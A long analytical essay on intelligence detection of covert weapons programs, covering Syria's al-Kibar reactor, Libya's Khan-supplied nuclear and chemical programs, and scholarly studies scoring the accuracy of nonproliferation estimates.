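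The samples from June 2008 contained graphite, stainless steel and particles of chemically processed natural uranium. Syria said the uranium came from the Israeli missiles, but the IAEA thought this improbable because of the particles' shape and how they were spread over the site. The graphite and steel were weaker evidence, because the graphite particles were too small for the agency to test whether they were pure enough for a reactor, and the steel could have had other uses.

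The purchases were also dual-use. Between 2002 and 2006, Syria's Atomic Energy Commission bought large quantities of barite, a mineral that makes concrete better at blocking radiation. It told the IAEA that the barite was for hospital radiotherapy rooms, but the shipping documents listed the purpose as acid filtration. The commission stopped the deliveries after the bombing. The IAEA could not rule out a nuclear purpose but did not claim to have proved one.

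In May 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building was very likely a reactor that Syria should have declared. It could not assess three other locations allegedly connected with the site, because Syria refused access and said they were military. The agency also complained that governments had not passed on their information in time, and that Israel had used force before inspectors could establish the facts. On June 9 the IAEA's board referred Syria to the UN Security Council, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

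### What inspectors have found since 2024

Assad's government let inspectors take samples at the three other locations in 2024, shortly before it fell. According to the Arms Control Association (2025), the IAEA found many particles of processed natural uranium at one of them, some of which were consistent with converting uranium ore concentrate into uranium oxide. This conversion is a step toward making reactor fuel. Syria's new president, Ahmad al-Sharaa, then granted the agency unrestricted access.

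The most important discovery came after Syria wrote to the IAEA on July 17, 2026, about a site that inspectors had never visited. Grossi went there in August with a team that had to "tear down walls" and squeeze through narrow passages to reach the uranium, according to the Associated Press' *Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons* (2026). The site held about 73 metric tons of natural uranium metal, 55 of them in fuel rods, according to a confidential IAEA document cited in *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran* (Murphy, 2026). The fuel had been made in Syria.

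*تقرير سري لـ«الذرية»: بنية دير الزور السورية تتوافق مع مفاعل نووي*, an article in the Saudi newspaper Okaz, puts the number of rods at 8,808. The IAEA estimated in 2011, from photographs and other evidence, that the reactor had 843 fuel channels. That is a little over ten rods per channel, so Syria had probably made enough fuel for at least one full load.

At al-Kibar, excavators have uncovered cooling equipment that the IAEA considers consistent with a reactor. The agency now states as fact that the building was a gas-cooled graphite reactor under construction. It also says that one of the three related locations was for converting uranium or making fuel, and that the other two were for storing construction material. The Associated Press' *UN report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* quotes the agency's report as saying that one of the storage sites was also for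 "planned reprocessing activities". Reprocessing is the separation of plutonium from used fuel, the missing step that had troubled reporters in 2008.

These findings make the weapons explanation stronger than it was in 2007. Syria had fuel, a nearly finished reactor well suited to making plutonium, and apparently a plan to extract the plutonium. But no inspector has reported finding a weapon design, and Grossi said the former government's intentions "cannot be judged". Inspectors found no nuclear material or equipment at two other locations they visited on August 19, but they were waiting for sample results when AFP's *Syria site infrastructure 'consistent with nuclear reactor'* appeared.

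North Korea's role remains less certain than the reactor's existence. The IAEA said in 2011 that its information suggested North Korean help, but its director general, Rafael Grossi, has no instructions to investigate further, according to AFP (2026). In September 2026 the agency said its outstanding questions about Syria were resolved, and diplomats drafted a resolution to close the file.

### A success or a near miss

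Al-Kibar can be called an intelligence success because analysts identified the reactor before Syria could run it, their main judgment was correct, and their caution about its purpose was reasonable given their evidence. The Christian Science Monitor's *With Syria 'reactor' video, U.S. sends a warning* reported that some experts took the 2008 disclosure as a message to other governments that U.S. intelligence agencies could detect more than those governments thought.

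The timing of the discovery makes that message less reassuring. US agencies had suspected nuclear cooperation since 2003 and had noticed the building a year or two before they understood what it was. If the interior photographs had reached them in the autumn of 2007 instead of the spring, Syria might already have started the reactor. The agencies could hardly have got a warning from more satellite images, because all the visible construction was finished by August. Warm water flowing back into the Euphrates might have revealed the reactor, but only once it was running.

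Success in finding the reactor therefore depended heavily on one set of photographs. Without them, the agencies would still have had a suspicious building in a suspicious region and evidence that North Korean nuclear specialists were working nearby. That might have justified requesting an inspection, but it would have been much weaker grounds for an attack, especially only four years after the invasion of Iraq.

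IAEA inspectors didn't find the reactor themselves. By the time governments told the agency about the site, Israel had destroyed the building and Syria had buried the remains.

Finding the reactor did not expose the whole program, either. American officials suggested in 2008 that the strike had ended it, but they could not tell reporters where the fuel was to come from. The IAEA learned of a uranium store almost nineteen years after the strike, when a new Syrian government reported it. Axios' *U.S. brokers secret deal on clandestine Syrian nuclear site* (2026) describes "Site 99", which Israel had watched closely for two years and believed held material from the al-Kibar project. Ynet's *73 tons of uranium revealed at secret nuclear site in Syria* suggests that inspectors may have found the uranium there, though the IAEA has not confirmed it.

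## Libya's program and the exposure of its supplier

Libya bought most of its centrifuge program from one supplier, a smuggling network run by Abdul Qadeer Khan, the founder of Pakistan's uranium enrichment program. Much of what intelligence agencies knew about Libya's program came from the seller's side, whereas in Syria they needed photographs from inside a building to understand what it was. They knew about many of Libya's purchases before it had assembled the equipment.

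### What Libya bought

Libya came under IAEA safeguards in July 1980, and it later confirmed that it had been trying to develop nuclear weapons since the mid-1980s. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008), Libya achieved little for most of that time. A foreign expert worked with Libyan technicians from the early 1980s until 1992, but by Libya's account they never produced a working centrifuge. Khan offered to sell Libya the technology in January 1984, and a senior Libyan official turned him down because the country lacked the trained people to use it. New meetings between 1989 and 1991 led to a deal for drawings and some parts, which Libya decided were not worth the price. The UN imposed an embargo in 1992, and much of the equipment Libya had ordered stayed in storage in Dubai.

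In 1995 Libya went back to Khan and bought far more. The table uses the IAEA's names for the two centrifuge models, L-1 and the more advanced L-2.

| Purchase | Date | What Libya had done with it by December 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 assembled L-1 centrifuges and parts for 200 more | 1997 | Started three sizes of cascade (linked groups of centrifuges), completed none, and moved the equipment in April 2002 for security |
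| About 2 metric tons of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich | 2000 and 2001 | Stored it |
| 10,000 L-2 centrifuges | Ordered after September 2000; parts arrived in bulk from December 2002 | Had no complete machines from this order, because the rotating parts never came |
| A precision machine workshop | Late 2001 | Had not made the missing parts |
| Documents on designing and making a nuclear weapon | Late 2001 or early 2002 | No sign of any weapon work |

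Libya was therefore a long way from an operating enrichment plant. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Details told of Libya's nuclear bid*, experts think about 3,000 centrifuges running for a year can make enough material for one bomb. At that rough rate, 10,000 machines could have supplied about three bombs a year. The largest cascade Libya had started to install had 64 machines and would have needed nearly half a century to make enough for one bomb, if such a small cascade could reach weapons grade at all.

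Libya also had no way to make more uranium hexafluoride gas. It owned 2,263 metric tons of yellowcake from Niger, but the conversion plant it had bought in 1986 could not produce the gas and never ran. The Los Angeles Times (2004) reported that the weapon documents contained old Chinese designs, and the IAEA concluded that Libya could not have made the components.

But Libya's record may understate the danger. The nuclear analyst David Albright told the Los Angeles Times that Khan's network was ready to send experts to Libya by the time Libya ended its program.

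### A supply chain in thirteen countries

Khan obtained centrifuge designs in the 1970s while working in the Netherlands, and he built a network of foreign suppliers for Pakistan's program. He later used the network to sell to other countries. By the early 2000s he was running the business through associates in Dubai, with a factory in Malaysia.

The know-how for Libya's centrifuges came from one source, but the IAEA traced the components and equipment through thirteen countries, including Switzerland, South Africa, Turkey and Japan. Intermediaries divided the manufacturing among companies. For example, two Turkish businessmen supplied electronics, aluminum casings and electrical cabinets, according to a Malaysian police report that the Los Angeles Times (2004) described.

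People in such a chain may know very little about the customer. Libya had earlier used a different intermediary to buy designs for four nuclear facilities, including a pilot plant that could have recovered about 10 kilograms of plutonium a year. Engineers who had drawn the designs in 1986 told the IAEA they knew that the work was secret and that the plants had to suit a hot, dry climate, but did not know who the client was.

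Khan's arrangement was convenient for buyers, but it put designs, manufacturing and shipping for several countries in the hands of one group. An agency that infiltrated the group could learn about all of those countries' programs, and the concentrated supply of AI chips may create a similar opportunity. But Alex Bollfrass, writing in Good Authority, found that agencies' estimates are typically less accurate for programs that rely heavily on imports.

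### How American and British agencies got inside

During the 1990s the agencies had occasional clues that Khan was discussing sales. In April 2000 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee linked Khan to shipments of enrichment equipment to a customer it thought was Libya. The WMD Commission also gives 2000 as the year of the discovery that centrifuge technology was going to Libya. US agencies later learned that Khan's network had supplied Libya with a weapon design.

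How they learned this is still mostly secret. CIA director George Tenet said in 2004 that spies had penetrated the network in daring operations over several years, and that the CIA and the British had pieced together its front companies, finances and factories. He did not say whether the spies were members of the network, people who dealt with it or officers who broke in.

The agencies then had to decide when to act. Tobey (2017), in *Cooperation in the Libya WMD Disarmament Case*, quotes Tenet arguing for patience because the rest of the network can hide and grow back if governments seize the first shipment they find. After April 2000, while the agencies waited, Libya received its uranium hexafluoride, the weapon documents and most of its L-2 parts. The CIA thought it was watching Khan too closely for him to do much harm, but the IAEA later found that much of the network's sensitive information,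 including material on weapon design, was in electronic form, so governments can't be sure they have found every copy.

The detection lag was about five years counting from Libya's 1995 decision to revive the program, or about fifteen counting from the mid-1980s, when Libya says its effort to get weapons began. US agencies had already judged in a 1999 NIE that Libya could have a nuclear weapon by 2015.

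### The interception of the BBC China

In the autumn of 2003 the agencies learned that centrifuge parts were being shipped to Libya on a German-owned ship, the BBC China. Stopping the ship would warn Khan, so the Americans first approached Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf. On September 25 Tenet showed him blueprints that should have been in a vault in Islamabad and told him that Khan was selling Pakistan's secrets.

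On October 3, with German and Italian consent, the ship docked at the Italian port of Taranto. Inspectors removed five 40-foot containers holding thousands of centrifuge parts. The cargo documents listed the parts as "used machine parts", which would have given a customs officer little reason to open the containers.

The seizure would not have been possible without intelligence, but American officials later argued over whether the Proliferation Security Initiative, a new agreement among governments to stop illicit weapons shipments, also deserved credit. Condoleezza Rice said the seizure showed the initiative's value. Tenet wrote that the initiative had almost nothing to do with it. Tobey thinks governments would almost certainly have stopped the ship without the initiative, but that it made the task easier because Germany and Italy had both joined.

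### Nine months of talks

Libya had approached the British before any of this. In March 2003, as the invasion of Iraq began, a British intelligence official brought Tenet a message from Muammar Qadhafi's son Saif al-Islam and Musa Kusa, Libya's head of external intelligence, saying they wanted to "clear the air" about Libya's weapons programs. President Bush and Prime Minister Tony Blair agreed to have intelligence officers find out whether Libya was serious.

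At a meeting in April, Kusa admitted that Libya had broken almost every arms control treaty it had signed. But he wanted a sign of good faith first and said nothing about verification. Stephen Kappes, the CIA officer leading the American side, refused to offer anything until the United States could check that the weapons were gone. Two more meetings, in May and August, did not settle the matter. In September Qadhafi told Kappes that he wanted to "clean the file", but he objected to inspections and would accept only "visits".

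On October 7 a British officer told the Libyans about the BBC China. They replied that people who knew nothing of the talks had ordered the shipment before the talks began. They also agreed to let American and British experts in, and the first team arrived on October 19. The Libyans were evasive, particularly about nuclear work, and the experts left knowing that Libya was still withholding information.

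Kappes and his British counterpart confronted the Libyans with more evidence in late November. During a second visit, from December 1 to 12, Libya acknowledged its nuclear weapons program, the uranium hexafluoride, about 25 tons of mustard agent and the weapon documents from Khan. Negotiators met in London on December 16 and spent hours arguing over a public statement, because the Libyan draft did not mention banned weapons. Blair called Qadhafi two days later. On December 19 Libya announced that it was giving up its nuclear and chemical weapons programs and its longer-range missiles.

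The agencies had therefore discovered the main nuclear purchases before Libya admitted to them. Libya's disclosure confirmed the purchases, let experts see how little of the equipment worked, and gave the size of the declared chemical stockpile. It also revealed some nuclear surprises, which the WMD Commission described only in its classified report.

IAEA inspectors had missed much more. Libya had not reported several uranium imports or its conversion experiments. The Los Angeles Times reported that Libya had also separated a very small amount of plutonium between 1984 and 1990, using a reactor that the IAEA was monitoring.

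### What the official reviews credited and faulted

The WMD Commission called the intelligence agencies' work on Libya "for the most part" a success. The commission could compare their earlier judgments with what Libya declared and inspectors saw in 2004.

| Subject | Judgment before the disclosure | Result in 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear equipment | Libya was getting centrifuge technology and uranium hexafluoride | Correct |
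| Nuclear timing | A warhead was possible as early as 2007 | Unrealistic |
| Mustard agent | At most about 100 metric tons | About 24 metric tons |
| Chemical bombs | About 1,000 | More than 3,500 unfilled aerial munitions |
| Missiles | Libya was trying to extend the range of its Scuds | Correct, with possible errors about scale and pace |
| Biological weapons | At least small-scale research | Unconfirmed |

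The agencies knew what nuclear equipment Libya had but not how well it could use it. Before 1999, analysts had considered Libya inept. When reports of the new purchases came in, they overcorrected and moved the earliest date Libya could have a weapon from 2015 to 2007. The commission said that analysts, as on Iraq, had confused buying parts with being able to make them work. They did so partly because collectors had brought them much information about purchases but little about engineering.

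The CIA had warned of serious technical challenges, and the 2001 NIE assumed that Libya would get foreign help. Despite these caveats, the estimates gave policymakers a worst case, the date by which Libya "could" finish a warhead, without any likelihood they could use to judge it.

The chemical estimate was right that Libya had the weapons but wrong about the quantities. It put the amount of agent roughly four times too high and the number of bombs far too low. Analysts had based their figures partly on how much Libya's plants could produce, because satellites and other instruments had provided little information. Chemical plants have few distinguishing features when seen from above.

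The agencies did better on missiles. They knew where the facilities were, who worked there and which countries were helping, and they were right to doubt Libya's ability to build missiles on its own. The commission still hesitated to give a final verdict because Libya's missile disclosures were limited.

British agencies reached similar conclusions, and inspectors later confirmed most of their assessments of Libya's nuclear, chemical and missile holdings. Lord Butler's 2004 review of British weapons intelligence counted Libya and the Khan network among cases that were "to a greater or lesser extent success stories". The review credited much of this success to close collaboration between agencies and departments. Its praise is weaker evidence of the quality of the analysis than the American commission's comparison, which examined the judgments one by one.

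### Why Qadhafi gave up the program

Qadhafi's reasons for changing course determine how much credit detection deserves. The seizure of the BBC China cannot explain the first approach, which came more than six months earlier. *2011 Libyan Disclosures*, an article on Libya's chemical weapons, cites former American officials who said Libya had made earlier offers in 1992 and 1999.

Sanctions explain Libya's long search for a deal better than anything that happened in 2003. For years they had restricted its oil exports and discouraged foreign investment. Kappes thought Libya wanted money for its decrepit oil industry and access to Western education. He remembered a modern clinic standing idle because Libya had too few trained staff. Qadhafi was also offering to give up a nuclear program that had cost a great deal and produced no enriched uranium.

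Bush administration officials put more weight on fear. Douglas Feith, a senior Pentagon official, said Qadhafi decided to disclose the program once Bush had made clear how dangerous his position was, according to The Washington Times (2004). Feith had an interest in defending the Iraq war, but the approach in March fits his claim, and so does the timing of the London meeting, three days after American troops captured Saddam Hussein. The earlier offers, though, show that Libya was looking for a way out before the invasion of Iraq. Fear may have made it hurry.

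Detection probably had its greatest effect on the terms of the deal. Libya spent the spring and summer of 2003 trying to get a reward without verification while parts for its centrifuges were still being made and shipped. It heard what the agencies knew four days after the seizure, and experts were in the country within two weeks. It made its fullest admissions only after seeing more evidence in November. The Americans' discretion about the seizure may also have helped. Saif al-Islam later said it convinced his father that they did not intend to humiliate him.

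This version comes largely from intelligence officers. Tobey relies heavily on Tenet's memoir, and Tenet had a strong incentive to stress the CIA's part, but the sequence of dates supports his account. Without the intelligence, Libya would probably still have offered a deal, but it could have left much more of its nuclear program out.

### What Libya left out

Libya's nuclear disclosure was incomplete. The timeline it gave the IAEA in December 2003 left out its dealings with Khan before 1995, which the agency learned about in 2007 from members of the network. Libya had lost or could not produce many of the older records, so the IAEA called several Libyan statements "not inconsistent" with the evidence. That is a weaker finding than "consistent", which the agency uses only for claims it has enough information to confirm. But inspectors found no hidden enrichment plant or weapon work.

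The chemical omission was more serious. Libya joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 2004 and declared 24.7 metric tons of mustard agent and 3,563 empty bombs. On November 1, 2011, after rebels had overthrown Qadhafi, the new authorities reported finding more weapons, according to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW, 2011), which carries out inspections under the convention. Inspectors confirmed the find in January 2012, almost eight years after the original declaration.

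The additional stock raised the total to 26.3 metric tons, so Libya had left about 6 percent of its mustard agent undeclared. This stock was small but more useful militarily than the rest, because it included artillery shells and bombs already filled with mustard. The agent Libya had declared was in bulk containers and would have been of little use on a battlefield. Westcott (2014) reported in *Libya destroys all useable chemical weapons* that the final stage of destruction covered 517 artillery projectiles, eight 250-kilogram bombs and 45 bomb components.

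All the new finds were at Ruwagha, the depot that also held the declared stock, when OPCW (2012) inspectors examined them. Earlier inspectors probably had not overlooked them there. Westcott writes that the munitions went to Ruwagha after their discovery, and *2011 Libyan Disclosures* mentions reports of two undeclared sites.

Donald Mahley, who led the removal of the weapons, said that in 2004 the Libyans took the American and British teams wherever they asked to go, but the teams had to know where to ask. Regular inspections under the convention begin with the sites a state declares, and no government had ever used the convention's procedure for demanding a search of other sites. The agencies had estimated that Libya had up to 100 tons, and Libya declared about 24. That gap was a possible reason to keep looking, but after the agencies' errors on Iraq it was at least as reasonable to blame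 the estimate, and most of the gap was the agencies' mistake.

By 2005 analysts were also feeling priorities shift away from Libya. The WMD Commission noted that year that Libya had been much less open about its chemical and biological work than about its nuclear program, and it reported that intelligence officers worried their colleagues thought "Libya is done". Inspectors eventually learned about the shells from a new government that had no reason to protect the old one's secret, as the IAEA later did with Syria's uranium.

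## What studies of many estimates show about accuracy

The Soviet, Iraqi, Syrian and Libyan cases include two large misses, one large false alarm and two programs that agencies exposed in time. But to find a base rate, meaning how often estimates of a given kind have been right or wrong, researchers have to score many ordinary estimates along with the notorious ones. They have done this mostly for nuclear weapons, so their figures are a poor guide to how well agencies find biological or chemical programs.

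### Why famous cases mislead

Legislatures rarely hold hearings on accurate estimates, and Alex Bollfrass, who compared Cold War estimates from several countries, pointed out in Good Authority that inquiries and news investigations reveal errors but not how competent analysts ordinarily are. According to an essay on the accuracy of estimates from the CIA, a senior official who reads NIEs tends to judge them all by the two or three that made an impression on him.

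A selection effect also makes agencies look better than they are, because the record can include only programs that were eventually discovered. Kaplow and Gartzke (2016) note in *Predicting Proliferation* that quantitative studies of why states seek the bomb use data on all known nuclear weapons programs. Those data omit any program that is still secret. Suppose that 20 states have had covert programs. Agencies found 12 of them in time, defectors or wars later exposed four more, and four are still secret. A researcher would see 16 programs and calculate a detection rate of 75 percent, when the true rate is 60 percent. Any estimate that cleared one of the last four states would also count as correct.

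This effect is probably smaller for nuclear weapons than for biological ones, because most states that build a nuclear bomb also test it, and a nuclear test is hard to hide. But no study can fully correct for it.

Other judgments are never scored. The CIA essay gives the example of a report that a foreign leader is in serious trouble. If he survives, outsiders may never learn whether he was in trouble at all. Analysts also sometimes predict how other countries would respond to an American action that the United States never takes.

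### Miller's score for 199 American judgments

*Learning to Predict Proliferation* (Miller 2021) scored American assessments from 1957 to 1966 of whether foreign countries intended to get nuclear weapons. An assessment counted as correct if analysts gave an event better than even odds and it happened within the stated period, usually ten years, or gave it less than even odds and it didn't happen. According to the *Online Appendix for "Learning to Predict Proliferation"*, 199 assessments were clear enough to test. Another 54, about a fifth of the total, used words such as "could" or "might" and were too vague.

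Overall, close to 80 percent of the testable assessments were correct, but accuracy changed sharply within the set. The counts below were calculated from the percentages in the appendix.

| Years | Correct when predicting proliferation | Correct when predicting none | All correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957–1958 | 14 of 32 | 7 of 11 | 21 of 43 (49%) |
| 1960–1966 | 43 of 51 | 92 of 105 | 135 of 156 (87%) |

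Analysts can score well on uncommon events by always predicting that nothing will happen, so it helps to compare their accuracy with the accuracy of that rule. The rule would have been right 58 percent of the time in 1957 and 1958, more often than the agencies were. In the 1960s it would have been right 64 percent of the time, but the agencies did much better.

The agencies did not cut their false alarms merely by raising their threshold. They caught 78 percent of the cases of proliferation in the first period and 77 percent in the second, while the share of innocent cases they wrongly flagged fell from 72 percent to 8 percent. McClelland's measure of how well evidence separates the two groups rises accordingly:

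1957–1958: d′ = z(0.78) − z(0.72) ≈ 0.2

1960–1966: d′ = z(0.77) − z(0.08) ≈ 2.1

In the late 1950s the agencies could hardly tell the two groups apart. These figures are rough because Miller's sample includes repeated judgments about the same countries (20 each for West Germany and Japan). An analyst who is right about Japan in 1963 will probably be right again in 1964.

Miller attributes the improvement to learning from early failures. In the 1950s the agencies wrongly suspected Belgium, Canada, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Sweden and West Germany at least twice each, and in the 1960s they did much better on the same seven countries. New satellites are an unlikely explanation, because the nuclear programs photographed by the first system, which began work in 1959, were mostly in Asia and the Middle East, while many of the improved estimates concerned Western Europe. President Kennedy's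 interest in the subject came too late to explain the change, since accuracy had already risen by 1960. Vaguer language doesn't explain it either, because the analysts didn't start using it.

This argument is mostly by elimination, though it has some direct support. The CIA reviewed its 1958 estimate in 1960, and Miller found that the later reasoning about West Germany and Japan was largely sound. A similar estimate from 1974 scored 89 percent, so the improvement seems to have lasted.

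However, most of these judgments were about what a government would decide, often a friendly and fairly open one, which is easier than finding a hidden plant in a hostile country. The agencies became less accurate about Israel after 1958, when it was building a secret nuclear program. Assessments with a time frame narrower than the usual ten years were also about 34 percentage points less likely to be correct, other things being equal.

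### Other studies and their different scores

Bollfrass compared American, British, West German and East German estimates from the Cold War. He calculated that the American and British estimates were correct well over 90 percent of the time, with the Americans slightly ahead, and that continental European services were wrong half the time. His article was for general readers and does not give the number of estimates or the rule for scoring them, so readers cannot tell whether his figure conflicts with Miller's or only reflects a more generous rule.

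Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount reached a much harsher verdict in a 2014 article, *Misestimation*. *Misunderestimation* (2006), apparently an early version of the article, covered 16 of the 25 states thought to have tried to develop nuclear weapons. It concluded that the United States had overestimated programs much more often than it had underestimated them or judged them correctly, mainly for policy-related reasons. In *Weapons grade*, Koch reports that Montgomery in 2010 counted nine overestimates among 16 countries, from Germany in the 1940s to Iraq in the 1990s.

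Montgomery's leading example shows that an estimate's score can change after the study is published. He argued that American warnings about North Korea had followed policy, becoming more ominous in the early 2000s as relations worsened, and he doubted the claim that North Korea had a developed uranium enrichment program. In November 2010 North Korea showed the American scientist Siegfried Hecker a modern enrichment plant with about 2,000 centrifuges. The plant doesn't prove that the earlier warnings were right about timing or scale, but it makes them a much weaker example of exaggeration.

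### Whether agencies mostly overestimate or underestimate

The studies disagree about how often estimates are wrong and in which direction. Bollfrass found that underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates since the 1960s, and described the exaggeration of Iraq's weapons as a major exception. In *Separating isotope facts from fallacies*, he acknowledges that Jonas Schneider, like Montgomery and Mount, found a tendency to overestimate.

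| Researcher | What the researcher scored | More common error |
|---|---|---|
| Miller | Judgments of intentions, 1957–1958 | Overestimates, 18 to 4 |
| Miller | Judgments of intentions, 1960–1966 | Underestimates, 13 to 8 |
| Montgomery | Progress of programs in 16 countries | Overestimates, in 9 countries |
| Bollfrass | Estimates of progress since the 1960s | Underestimates, 10 to 1 |

Part of the disagreement comes from the difference between intentions and capabilities. Many countries could build a bomb but few decide to, so an analyst who infers plans from reactors and physicists will predict too many nuclear states. American analysts made this mistake in the late 1950s. Bollfrass's later study examined American, British and West German assessments of India and Argentina. It found that analysts generally described current capabilities accurately but had much more trouble with intentions,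 and that only a minority of the assessments were clear overestimates.

Estimates of when a country would get nuclear weapons have been both too late and too early. After the Second World War, American agencies thought the Soviet Union would most probably have a bomb in 1953, according to War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*. In July 1949 the CIA still ruled out a Soviet bomb before mid-1951, as Jackson, Gallagher and colleagues recount in *Book Review Roundtable*. The Soviets tested one that August. In October 1964 the agencies thought India could have about a dozen weapons by 1970, but India took about two decades longer to build that many.

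Whether an estimate counts as accurate can depend heavily on the scoring rule. In 1969, British analysts predicted that India would not develop a nuclear capability within five years. India tested a device five years and four months later. A strict scorer would count the forecast as correct, but a minister who had relied on it would probably disagree.

The period covered also affects the ratio, because a count that starts in the 1960s leaves out the years when American agencies raised most of their false alarms about intentions. Even so, Miller's ratio for the 1960s is less than two to one, far from Bollfrass's ten to one.

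Differences in subject and period still don't explain why Bollfrass and Montgomery disagree, because both were judging the progress of programs. They may have counted differently. Montgomery gave each country one verdict, whereas Bollfrass seems to have counted estimates, so a country that agencies underestimated year after year would count more in his total. His ratio of underestimates to overestimates may also rest on very few errors. If he had scored 220 estimates and 95 percent were right, there would be only 11 errors, ten of them underestimates. Another scholar who classified two of those ten as overestimates would get a ratio of eight to three.

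The ten-to-one figure is therefore too uncertain to use as a forecast. A safer conclusion is that agencies have often overestimated how many states would want nuclear weapons and have sometimes missed secret work by the states that did.

### What went with better and worse estimates

Bollfrass found that estimates were less accurate for larger and more complex programs. Agencies collected more information about these programs, but apparently not enough to make up for the difficulty of assessing them. Agencies were also more likely to misjudge programs that produced nuclear energy, probably because so much of the equipment is dual-use.

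Bollfrass found that estimates were less accurate for programs that imported heavily, which is surprising because foreign suppliers give agencies more places to look. British and American intelligence had watched Abdul Qadeer Khan since his early days as an importer for Pakistan, yet still underestimated Pakistan's progress. Montgomery found that the parts in secret nuclear deals were often very poor and that foreign help could even slow a program down, which may be one reason deliveries can mislead analysts. An analyst who treats each shipment as progress will then overestimate how far the buyer has come, as American analysts did with Libya.

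Estimates were more accurate where IAEA inspections were stricter. Even inspectors who only check the accounts of declared plants make secret work nearby harder to hide, and intelligence agencies can use their reports. British analysts followed safeguards information on individual Indian plants after India's 1974 nuclear test. IAEA officials were the first foreigners to visit Argentina's enrichment plant after the government revealed it in 1983. American analysts had not mentioned the plant in their earlier assessments, although the CIA later claimed to have known about it since 1981. A former Argentine official said that an American attaché had asked to inspect the site because of satellite images, but that his hosts camouflaged everything and he found nothing.

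The link between inspections and accuracy may not be entirely causal, since a state that accepts strict inspections may have less to hide. Promises can also mislead analysts. American and British agencies failed to foresee India's test partly because they assumed India would not use material from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. But India had openly said it did not think a peaceful explosion would break the agreement.

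A government's refusal to sign an agreement can be more informative than a signature. India's rejection of the Non-Proliferation Treaty kept analysts alert to the possibility of an Indian bomb. Argentina also rejected the treaty, though it probably never meant to build a bomb.

More information did not reliably help analysts judge a country's intentions. India was a democracy with visible facilities and a lively public debate, which gave analysts plenty of material, but they still could not tell what its leaders would do. The leaders themselves had often not decided. West Germany had sold Argentina a power reactor and kept close ties with its scientists. It understood Argentine technology well for a country with a modest intelligence service, but its access did not give it a firm view of Argentina's plans.

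Collecting information on intentions can still be useful. When American agencies reviewed their failure to warn of India's test, they found that analysts had paid little attention to the few reports that pointed to it, and that collectors had not followed up on those reports. Each group of collectors assumed that finding hard evidence was mainly someone else's job.

### How far to trust a stated probability

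Policymakers also need to know whether events that analysts call almost certain nearly always happen. In Miller's sample, only 6 of the 14 predictions he coded as certain came true in 1957 and 1958, compared with 29 of 31 in the 1960s.

The largest test of this kind of judgment is a survey reported in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), which collected 63,130 judgments from 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty countries. The officials estimated the probability that statements were true, such as that NATO's members spend more on defense than the rest of the world combined. Statements they gave a 90 percent chance were true only 57 percent of the time, and those they gave a 10 percent chance were true 32 percent of the time. They were overconfident in both directions, but more so when they believed a claim than when they doubted it, a pattern that leads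 to false alarms.

Two minutes of training significantly reduced the officials' overconfidence. But they were answering quickly and from intuition, while an NIE goes through weeks or months of review, which may remove some of the error or even reverse it. The same article describes a study by David Mandel and Alan Barnes of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, which found them underconfident. A smaller study by Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner of 99 forecasts by American analysts found overconfidence on some subjects and underconfidence on others.

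Mandel and Tetlock (2018), in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, argued that influential insiders had shaped the standard practices of intelligence analysis without testing them, and that some might make analysis worse. Checking whether reports comply with analytic standards is also difficult. In *Better Together*, 15 trained raters used the criteria in ODNI's analytic standards to grade 64 reports on invented problems. Individual raters' grades were unreliable, and dependable grades required groups of at least three.

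### How earlier failures change the proof analysts demand

*Proof of the Bomb* (Nutt, 2019) argues that intelligence agencies set their standard of proof in reaction to their last major failure. On this theory, an agency that has had a serious miss pursues unlikely leads and accepts weaker evidence for fear of another miss. After a serious false alarm, it requires nearly conclusive evidence. A failure counts as major only if policymakers and the agency agree that there was a lapse and that it was damaging or could have been. *Article Review 119* (Bakich, 2019) describes the theory and its weaknesses.

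Nutt tested this by comparing how American and Israeli agencies judged Libya and Syria. Israel was slow to believe that one scientist could supply Libya with a nuclear program, and it was unaware of the program when Libya gave it up in December 2003. After missing it, Israeli agencies became suspicious of Syria earlier than the Americans did, although the two had similar information. The Americans, who had just been wrong about Iraq, held back until 2007, when, according to Bakich, Israel gave them photographs from inside the reactor. Vice President Cheney had pressed American analysts about Syria but did not persuade them, which suggests that their caution did not simply follow their leaders' wishes.

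The theory seems to fit American estimates from 1991 to 2007. In 1991, U.S. agencies discovered that they had missed most of Iraq's nuclear program, and in 2002 they accepted weak evidence that Iraq had revived it. In 2007, after that false alarm, they had only low confidence that Syria's reactor was part of a weapons program. The same year, they judged that Iran had halted its weapons program in 2003. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Behind Iran's nuclear weapons "halt"* (2008), that estimate greatly changed the agencies' view of Iran's intentions but barely changed their view of its capabilities.

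But three episodes can't prove the theory, and each had other causes. By 2002 the agencies had also failed to prevent the attacks of September 11, 2001, and the country was preparing for war. Nutt cites those attacks to explain why Americans were quick to judge Libya. Yet American and British agencies had connected Khan's network with Libya in 2000, so the attacks can explain at most what happened later. In 2007 the agencies expressed high confidence that Iran had halted its program. Greater skepticism alone would not have justified that confidence, which suggests they had new evidence. Bakich similarly objects that the Iran case makes it hard to separate the effect of past failure from the effect of the evidence.

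He also notes that missing a threat doesn't always lead analysts to accept weaker evidence afterward. After September 11, American analysts mostly doubted reports of links between Iraq and al-Qaeda, while political appointees in the Defense Department were readier to believe them.

After missing India's 1974 nuclear test, agencies began to portray India as more eager for an arsenal than it was, which gives Nutt's theory some support from an earlier period. Miller's figures for the 1950s and 1960s are harder to reconcile with the theory, because American analysts reduced their false alarms in those decades without missing more cases. Their early errors may have been too obscure to count as major failures. If so, agencies may learn more from a quiet review than from a scandal, though the evidence for this is limited.

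### Iran after inspectors lost access

Iran is the current test of how well agencies can judge a program without inspectors. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on June 13, 2025, and the United States struck Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on June 22. Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA, and inspectors lost access to the bombed sites and to Iran's enriched uranium.

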